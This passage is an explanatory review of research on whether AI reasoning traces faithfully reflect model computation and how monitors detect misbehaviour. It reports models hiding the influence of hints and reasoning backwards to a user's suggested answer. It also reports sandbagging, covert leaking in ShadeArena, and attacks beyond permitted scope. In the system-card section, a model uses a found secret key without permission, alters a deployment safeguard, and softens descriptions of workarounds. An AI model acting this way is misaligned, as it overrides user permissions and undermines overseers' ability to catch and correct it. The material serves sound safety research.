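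The 90% figure is consistent with individual traces rarely acknowledging the hint. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of acknowledging it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A monitor usually has only the one trace that came with the action, and in this example that trace would fail to acknowledge the hint 87% of the time.

The distinction between omission and falsehood has some merit, and Barez and colleagues partly accept it, describing traces that leave out a mental shortcut as "lossy, not false". But omission is more serious in a cue test, because the researchers know that the model answered the same question differently without the hint. If the trace presents some other argument as sufficient, and that argument didn't lead the model to that answer before, the reader gets a wrong idea of what decided it. For someone checking whether a model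 favours certain job applicants, it makes little practical difference whether a trace that omits the influence of an applicant's name counts as false or only incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava's exact numbers deserve some caution, because the model they used as a judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements that human annotators identified. But the conclusion held when they repeated the dots test on traces that contained no words from the hint.

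### Predicting the answer to a related question

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, it should help someone predict similar decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this principle. The test doesn't need a cue that misleads the model, which they consider important because such cues mislead capable models less and less often. This problem is less pressing for open models, since Young's hints still changed between 20% and 45% of their answers, depending on the model.

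In a typical case, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then choose a similar patient from the same medical dataset who differs in one or two respects, such as age. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and has to guess what the first model will decide about the new patient. It makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) compares the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

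NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they eliminate 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations lower accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with NSGs ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, which correspond to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. No explanation could have achieved an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose measured NSG was 35.6%.

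Because a plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the others'. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, and the other models' explanations gave most of the same benefit. Much of what a predictor learns from an explanation may therefore be what a reasonable decision-maker would consider.

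Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors guessed wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was based on the principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

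In the income predictions, changing a person's race, sex or age had no effect on the rate of misleading explanations, while changing their education or occupation increased it. These results didn't support the idea that misleading explanations are most common where the model has something embarrassing to hide. Mayne and colleagues concluded that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the relevant facts. Moral dilemmas nevertheless had the worst average NSG, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

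Most of these experiments used explanations written for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the test directly to the traces of three small reasoning models and, before training them to write less, measured NSGs of 29.8% to 38.4%.

They also found that reading the trace reduced the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points when the change to the question altered the model's answer. In one case, the model classified a patient with low genetic risk as not having diabetes, and its trace described genetic risk as unimportant and glucose as the main factor. The model then classified an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk as having diabetes. All three predictors got this second answer right without the trace and wrong with it. The traces were therefore least useful for finding out what would have changed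 the model's answer, which is often why people want an explanation.

### Testing the tests

These methods often disagree about the same trace, so researchers have begun to test the methods themselves. This is difficult because it requires traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares each test with labels from human experts and reports their agreement as a kappa score, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a set of logic questions, adding mistakes to the trace was one of the better tests, with scores of 12.3 for traces from Llama 3.1 8B, 21.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.6 for GPT-4o and 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cutting the trace short scored below zero for two of the four models and no higher than 12.5 for the others. These are poor results for methods that researchers have used to draw general conclusions about faithfulness.

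However, the labels may be wrong, because an expert who reads a trace can't see the computation behind it. A test's result might differ from the expert's label because the test detected something the expert missed.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed. If a model could only have produced an output by working out a particular intermediate result, researchers know that the result was part of its reasoning and can check whether a faithfulness test assesses the trace correctly. This is a more reliable check than an expert's opinion, but it only works for tasks that allow such a deduction, which excludes explaining why a model rejected a job applicant.

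Training a model to do well on one test doesn't guarantee success on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares tests that alter the text a model reads with tests that alter the model's parameters, for example by making it forget a reasoning step. It finds that the two kinds are related but asymmetric, so a developer who optimizes for one can't assume the same progress on the other. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers report scores on a suite of tests covering different failures, which seems wiser than relying on a single score.

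### Are traces explanations?

Barez and colleagues argue that an unverified trace isn't enough to explain a model's answer. They require an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how these led to the answer, though it needn't mention every operation in the network. They doubt that current models' traces can reliably meet even this standard, because a network may pursue several routes to an answer at once, and a trace usually describes only one.

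They mainly worry that people already use traces as explanations. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on traces as a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. For example, a diagnostic system might copy its answer from a similar case in its training data and justify it with textbook reasoning. A doctor could check that reasoning but wouldn't know that the system was likely to fail on patients unlike those in the data.

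Mayne and colleagues accept that unfaithful explanations are widespread, but think it would be wrong to discard explanations altogether, since they helped predict the behavior of every model tested. This position is more compatible with that of Barez and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also recommend that people keep using traces for communication and monitoring, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

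They mainly disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. An NSG of 35% is useful to a company that wants a general idea of how a model makes decisions. It is of little use to a particular patient, because the doctor can't tell whether the explanation is helpful or among the 6% to 9% that misled every predictor. Barez and colleagues have the stronger case when an explanation has to justify an individual decision.

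Barez and colleagues argue that courts and coworkers can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often take a model's trace at face value. This is their answer to the common objection that people rationalize too, and society still accepts their explanations. They add that training can lead a model to omit its real objectives from the text. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether a model trying to hide something would give equally informative explanations.

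## What the model's activations show about its trace

The tests described so far compare a trace with the model's answers. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also compare the trace with the model's activations. This comparison may show, for example, that the model's answer was fixed long before the trace reached one.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple kind to find out whether a model has an answer to a yes-or-no question before it writes any reasoning. The method is to record the activations at the last token of the prompt, average them over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and do the same for "no". The difference between the averages is a direction, w:

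w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question scores higher the more closely the model's activations point in this direction. If questions that the model ends up answering "yes" reliably score higher, the activations contained information about the answer before the trace began. But *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe can also find information the model doesn't use. For example, a hiring model's activations may well encode an applicant's name even if the name doesn't affect the decision.

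To test whether information affects the answer, researchers edit the activations and let the model continue. In ablation, they remove the part of the activations h that lies along some direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

In patching, researchers replace activations with ones recorded on another question. If the answer changes, and similar edits in random directions change it less often, the information in the original activations probably contributed to the answer. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that the edit missed.

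In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could tell from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether a column in an addition problem received a carried 1. Dalton then tried, mostly without success, to make the model continue as if the carry had been different, which should have changed one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs of problems, patching in activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. Later stages of training barely changed how well probes could read the carries, but made the model's written reasoning more useful. Earlier versions of the model also answered more accurately when given traces from the final version.

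### Arithmetic and suggested answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, got from a question to its answer. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, approximates the model with a replacement made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others. Since the graph describes the replacement, they test it by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

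When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated a sum near 92, while another computed that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to do addition by a separate process. The model's description came after its answer, so the model couldn't have used it as a trace to do the sum.

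Other examples did involve a trace. In one, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, the model got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote a trace that ended at the new number.

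When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, by contrast, it did calculate the root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. In a third example, the model again had to find the cosine, but the user didn't suggest an answer. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method may have missed one.

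Unlike a cue test, the graph shows how the model fitted its working to the suggestion. Changing the 0.8 in the trace would probably have changed the final answer, but it wouldn't have shown that the model chose that number to fit the suggestion.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They also had a good idea of what they would find, unlike an auditor looking for an unknown problem. Their examples show that a model can reason backwards from a suggested answer while appearing to reason forwards, but not how often this happens. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

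### Answers that settle before the trace ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: applying a probe to the model's activations, making the model answer immediately, and having a second model read the text so far and judge whether it pointed to an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

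On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with similarly low accuracy and generally improved together. The researchers measured the average difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved, where 0 means the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

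They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but doesn't reveal this in the text. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% confidence to one option before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. This is a problem for someone who reads the trace to find out how sure the model is. But a person who is fairly sure of an answer may also go through the options to check it, and the check can matter. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 noticed that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer.

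At least some of the doubt expressed in the text was genuine. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were less than half as common per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. However, they did not consistently occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues suggest monitoring activations in addition to reading the text.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the moment of decision more precisely. They used a truncation test, forcing an answer after every sentence and recording the model's confidence p in it. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence i with the largest increase:

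Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence. If confidence after four sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence. The experiments tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, and kept only traces that had improved the model's answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged abruptly. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

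To test whether the later text still mattered, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. In one condition, they changed numbers after the boundary and left the rest of the trace intact. In the other, they changed numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it.

| Share of numbers altered | Answers unchanged, edits after the boundary | Answers unchanged, edits before the boundary |
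|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more. But the researchers' conclusion that later steps have "little to no influence" is too strong, since altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. They also trained probes to recognize the boundary so that a model could stop there and save tokens. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

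In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used a "logit lens", which calculates what the model would output if the activations partway through the network came from the last layer. At each step, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% for individual models and tasks.

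The researchers classified 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated" steps, in which the trace continues but the lens reading hardly changes. Some of this text seemed dispensable. Replacing it with text from elsewhere barely changed accuracy, and cutting a trace at such a step gave 7.8 percentage points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random one. But a flat reading that disagrees with the text could also mean that the lens failed to detect an answer the model had already written. Only 15% of the confabulated steps coincided with a clear case of the answer appearing in the lens reading at least two steps before it appeared in the text. The 58% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models keep writing after reaching an answer.

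These studies agree that a trace is an unreliable record of when a model reached its answer, but they disagree about why. Boppana and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Li, Yang and colleagues found large differences between tasks but no significant difference between their four main models. They also found that the trace and the lens tended to match less on tasks where writing a trace improved accuracy most, although one planning task accounted for much of this pattern. A trace can therefore be necessary for the answer and still be inaccurate about when the model reached it.

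### What a readable answer means

When a probe reads an answer from a model's activations, it may be detecting a candidate the model is about to mention rather than one it has decided on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model weighing several candidates in its trace has to name them, and that its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce it. They trained separate probes to predict the next candidate the model would mention and its final answer, using activations from just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. On a synthetic puzzle, the probes correctly predicted Qwen3.5-4B's next mention 96.6% of the time and its final answer 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance.

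They got the opposite result when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. Probes predicted the final answer much better than which option the model would mention next, often before it had written any of the options. The model, task and type of probe had all changed, and an experiment meant to separate their effects failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. It is therefore unclear how much this problem affects other studies, but researchers can check for it by testing both predictions at the same point.

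The answer a probe reads from the activations is also not always the one the model would give if it stopped there. In smaller versions of R1, Boppana and colleagues found that as the trace went on, the probe got better at predicting the final answer while the model's forced answers did not improve. Apparently, either the activations contained clues to where the reasoning was going that the model couldn't yet turn into an answer, or the instruction to answer at once disrupted the model. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: forcing an answer makes the model commit when it might have continued to deliberate. In some of their traces, the model gave one answer with high confidence and later replaced it with another, so the rest of the trace is needed to tell which answer will last.

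Early decisions also can't explain every omission. Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that a model could reach only with a trace. In those cases, the trace almost never presented sex as a reason.

### Faithful to the computation, useful to a monitor

Activations can provide evidence about whether a trace is faithful, but people who oversee AI systems usually want to know whether a monitor will catch a problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. They distinguish four properties and report two case studies.

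| Property | Meaning | Security case | Authority case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | An observer has access to the trace | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The trace reflects the computation behind the output | Some relevant causal evidence | Unverified |
| Mechanistic localizability | Researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour | Not established | Not found |
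| Behavioural monitorability | A monitor detects the behaviour better than a baseline on new cases | No better than the baseline on exact labels | 22 of 22 correct |

In the security case, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 analysed 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. Probes could detect from its activations whether its analysis identified a vulnerability, traced data flow or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. But the researchers recorded these activations while the model reread its own text, and a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

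The ablation experiment provides better evidence. Removing the direction associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is suggestive but just short of conventional statistical significance, and the scoring program could parse both verdicts in only 36 of the cases.

The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models. It received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling everything "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, all three jurors accepted the model's false claim that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate how much memory it needed. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null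 character, so null characters can't cause an overflow in this way.

These figures probably understate how well the jury would do in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included a high proportion of cases that monitors got wrong. When scored only on whether it distinguished correct analyses from all others, the jury got 66% against a baseline of 53%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two human experts agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. A more faithful trace would not have fixed this, because the problem was the jury's ability to judge the analysis.

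The authority case used the professor hint familiar from cue tests. The same model correctly answered that a passage about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, then switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that view to a Stanford professor. A monitor that saw the question, trace, final answer and correct answer classified all 22 test cases correctly. The researchers then tried to find where in the model the hint took effect. They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned:

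R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the hinted one, and R is the fraction of the preference lost to the hint that patching restores. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then R is 3/6, or one half. Patching a useful site would restore more in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in similar cases where it hadn't. Of seven tests, only an initial search found such sites, and the effect disappeared when the researchers checked them on other cases. The hint's influence may be spread across the model, or these methods may be too weak to find it.

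Neither study fully supports the argument. The security study doesn't establish that its traces were faithful, so it can't show that a monitor fails on faithful traces. In the authority study, a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, so we can't tell from the monitor's score whether the trace was useful. The general point still holds, because a monitor can misjudge an honest account and can catch bad behaviour without understanding its cause.

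Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they are claiming, what material they examined, and whether they tested or assumed each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Based on their study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, even though 73% of the sampled traces mentioned the professor.

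## Reading traces to detect misbehaviour

Researchers test how reliably traces reveal misbehaviour by giving a monitor cases in which they already know what the model did and counting the monitor's mistakes.

### What a monitor sees and what it returns

Most monitors are language models. A developer gives the monitor a record of what another model did and asks it a question about that record. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it received one of three records.

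| Monitor | What it sees, besides the model's inputs |
|---|---|
| Trace-only | The reasoning trace |
| Action-only | The outputs, the tool calls and what the tools returned |
| Full-context | All of these |

A tool call is an action the model takes outside the conversation, such as running a command or opening a web page. OpenAI uses full-context monitors in deployment. The other two monitors are useful in research because comparing them shows how much of the evidence comes from the trace and how much from the actions.

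OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can detect many severe kinds of misbehaviour from actions alone. If a model wipes a database, for example, the monitor doesn't need the reasoning trace to catch it. Actions are much less informative when a harmful act looks like an honest mistake. In sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. Its actions would show only wrong answers, while the trace might show that it could have given the right ones. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

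Traces can also show whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In a group of runs likely to produce violations, Astra considered in every trace what it was allowed to attack, yet often went on to attack simulated targets outside those limits. Someone who saw only the attacks might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood its instructions. But Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions.

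A monitor's performance depends heavily on the question it is given. "Did the model delete files without approval?" is fairly easy to answer, but a monitor given only this question will miss all other misbehaviour. "Did the model do anything wrong?" covers more but doesn't define what counts as wrong. OpenAI monitors its coding agents with a system that sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as uploading private data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan.

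Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. One way is to run the monitor on sessions that people have checked and found free of misbehaviour, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but gives staff more false alarms to investigate.

### True positives, true negatives and g-mean²

Two rates describe how well a monitor does at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of cases of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag.

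In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests that combines the two rates in a measure called g-mean². The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so its square is just the product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and researchers try it on 100 sessions with misbehaviour and 100 without. The results might look like this:

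| Alarm at a score of | Misbehaving sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more (flags everything) | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 30 or more | 95 | 40 | 95% | 60% | 0.57 |
| 60 or more | 80 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| 90 or more | 40 | 1 | 40% | 99% | 0.40 |
| Over 100 (flags nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A monitor that flags every session catches all the misbehaviour, but it scores zero because it clears none of the innocent sessions. It is useless in practice, since nobody can use its alarms to decide where to look. A monitor that flags nothing also scores zero, but ordinary accuracy would make it look good whenever misbehaviour is rare. If 5 sessions in 100 involve misbehaviour, it is right 95% of the time.

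A monitor that guesses at random can still achieve a g-mean² of up to 0.25. If it flags a random share q of all sessions, its TPR is q and its TNR is 1 − q, so its g-mean² is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.5, the equivalent of a coin toss for each session.

A high g-mean² doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with Astra, the monitor gave 34 of them a severity of 3 or higher. Suppose that 34 tasks did involve behaviour that severe, and that a monitor had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 99%. Its g-mean² would be an excellent 0.89. It would catch about 31 of the 34 cases, but it would also flag 1% of the other tasks, or about 542. Only about one alarm in 19 would be real. A developer that monitors rare misbehaviour therefore needs a TNR extremely close to 100%, or an easy way to check the alarms.

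### Three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues needed tasks where researchers could determine what the model had done without relying on its trace. Their tests make this possible in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. This resembles the cue tests of faithfulness, but the monitor can succeed even if the trace never mentions using the hint. It might detect that the argument shifts abruptly towards the hinted option. The monitor also has to recognize when a hint made no difference, so it can't score well by flagging every hint. The scoring excludes questions on which the effect of the change is mostly noise.

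Process tests use tasks with only a few possible routes to a solution. If a mathematics problem can only be solved with certain theorems, a model that solves it has presumably used them, and the monitor has to identify them. These tests measure whether a monitor can follow the reasoning. They don't involve misbehaviour, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the monitor would recognize a plan to cause harm.

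In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a property of the model's output that researchers can measure reliably. For example, a program can check whether a coding model cheated on its task, and the monitor looks for signs that the model intended to. These tests are the closest of the three kinds to ordinary monitoring, but they need examples of the behaviour, which a well-behaved model may rarely produce. OpenAI discards results based on fewer than three positive cases, though three is still very few for estimating a rate.

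OpenAI reports that monitorability generally improved as traces got longer, both in the original study and in its later tests of Astra. Monitors that saw the trace, alone or with everything else, also did substantially better than those that saw only the actions.

The first finding can be reconciled with that of Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that traces omitting a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. OpenAI varied how much reasoning the model did, whereas Chen and colleagues compared traces that may have been long because the question was hard or because the model was constructing an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. Letting a model write more can make it easier to monitor overall, even if a particular long trace is no more trustworthy than a short one.

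### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI found that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which nobody encouraged the model to avoid detection.

OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that affects how much a model writes before it answers, and compared traces of similar length. Averaged over the tests, Astra's trace-only score was lower than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. Its full-context score was also significantly lower at most lengths, but its action-only score was higher. A full-context monitor is given everything an action-only monitor is given, so what Astra's actions revealed apparently didn't make up for what was missing from its traces.

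Most of the gap in the trace-only scores came from traces that were short or completely empty, or that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. With longer traces, the gap largely closed on three tests:

- ShadeArena, in which a model carries out a covert side task, such as leaking confidential figures
- coding tasks that have no legitimate solution
- health questions with missing evidence

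The familiar problem of traces omitting a hint remained, even with more writing, on a test of destructive actions and on another that added a patient's opinion to a health question. In both tests, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent argument for each answer.

On the impossible coding tasks, Astra also did worse when its traces were short but not empty. One reason was that it described its workarounds in milder terms than Sol, which was more explicit about bypassing the rules. OpenAI says the wording is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment. Much of the difference also came from where the monitor drew the line.

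Comparing traces of equal length helps explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but it understates the practical problem. A user chooses a level of effort and gets whatever length of trace the model produces. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, more of its traces were empty or nearly so, and its trace-only score was lower on almost every test. Comparing the models at the same effort level is more relevant to a company deciding how far to rely on a monitor.

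OpenAI examined the five tests with especially large gains in action-only scores and found a real improvement in only two, so the higher scores are also less reassuring than they seem.

| Test | Main reason for Astra's higher action-only score |
|---|---|
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Its answers cited the opinion more often |
| Encoded version of a science exam | Its answers cited the added information more often |
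| ShadeArena | It was worse at concealing what it had done |
| Asking for confirmation before acting | The monitor missed two cases involving Sol |
| Impossible coding tasks | The monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's innocent runs |

In ShadeArena, both models leaked the same figures, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less willing to hide the leak. A later model could lose this kind of advantage simply by becoming more competent. The last two results, one of which is based on only two cases, come from the monitor's mistakes about Sol and don't show that Astra's actions reveal more.

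In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI predicts that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. It bases this prediction on two indirect measures, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which it acknowledges are imperfect.

### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to read

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because other tests indicated that it was better behaved than Sol. One of these tests replayed the 54,218 coding tasks mentioned above, which came from OpenAI employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn to the original conversation, while another model simulated the tools. The simulation was fairly convincing. When a judge had to choose between the original and Astra's replay, it mistook the replay for the real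 session 42.6% of the time (50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart).

| Severity | Tasks flagged, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks flagged, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| 4 | None | None |

In one severity 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in a running service's settings and, without asking permission, used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code so that it could deploy an emergency fix. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed.

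Poorer detection could explain some or all of the drop from 73 flags to 34, because OpenAI judged misalignment in these tasks from the models' traces, and Astra's traces contain less incriminating information. If false alarms are rare, the number of flags is roughly the number of bad actions multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. Astra could therefore have misbehaved as often as Sol if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was about 47% (34/73) of its rate for Sol. Better behaviour and poorer detection may well both have contributed to the drop.

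Other evidence for better behaviour depends less on the trace. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in very hard cybersecurity tasks. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. When Astra met a restriction such as an "access denied" message, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. These differences are much too large to be explained by a monitor misreading traces. However, they come from artificial tests, and Astra seems to notice such tests more often. In the replayed coding tasks, 9.6% of its traces showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

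The number of severe flags still fell by about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed this awareness. But OpenAI found the awareness by reading traces, so it couldn't exclude cases in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it in the trace. Less informative traces make it harder to interpret good results as well as to catch bad behaviour.

### Monitoring in deployment

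OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents before the Hugging Face incident. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tool use and reasoning after each session ended, then sent suspicious cases to people. This is a sensible way to learn what agents do, but because the review happens afterwards, it can't stop an attack in progress.

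The system also mainly covered employees' coding sessions and largely left out research, including the training runs and evaluations where new models' capabilities first appear. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models, aiming to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for deception, reward hacking, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards.

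OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, which matters because they may be tempted to let an evaluation continue if they are under pressure to finish it.

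By late October, the internal system had four automated layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as follows:

0. Activation probes
1. A model-based reviewer
2. An investigative agent
3. An automated investigation

Activation probes are the only layer in this list that reads the model's internal state directly, so they might still help when a trace is empty.

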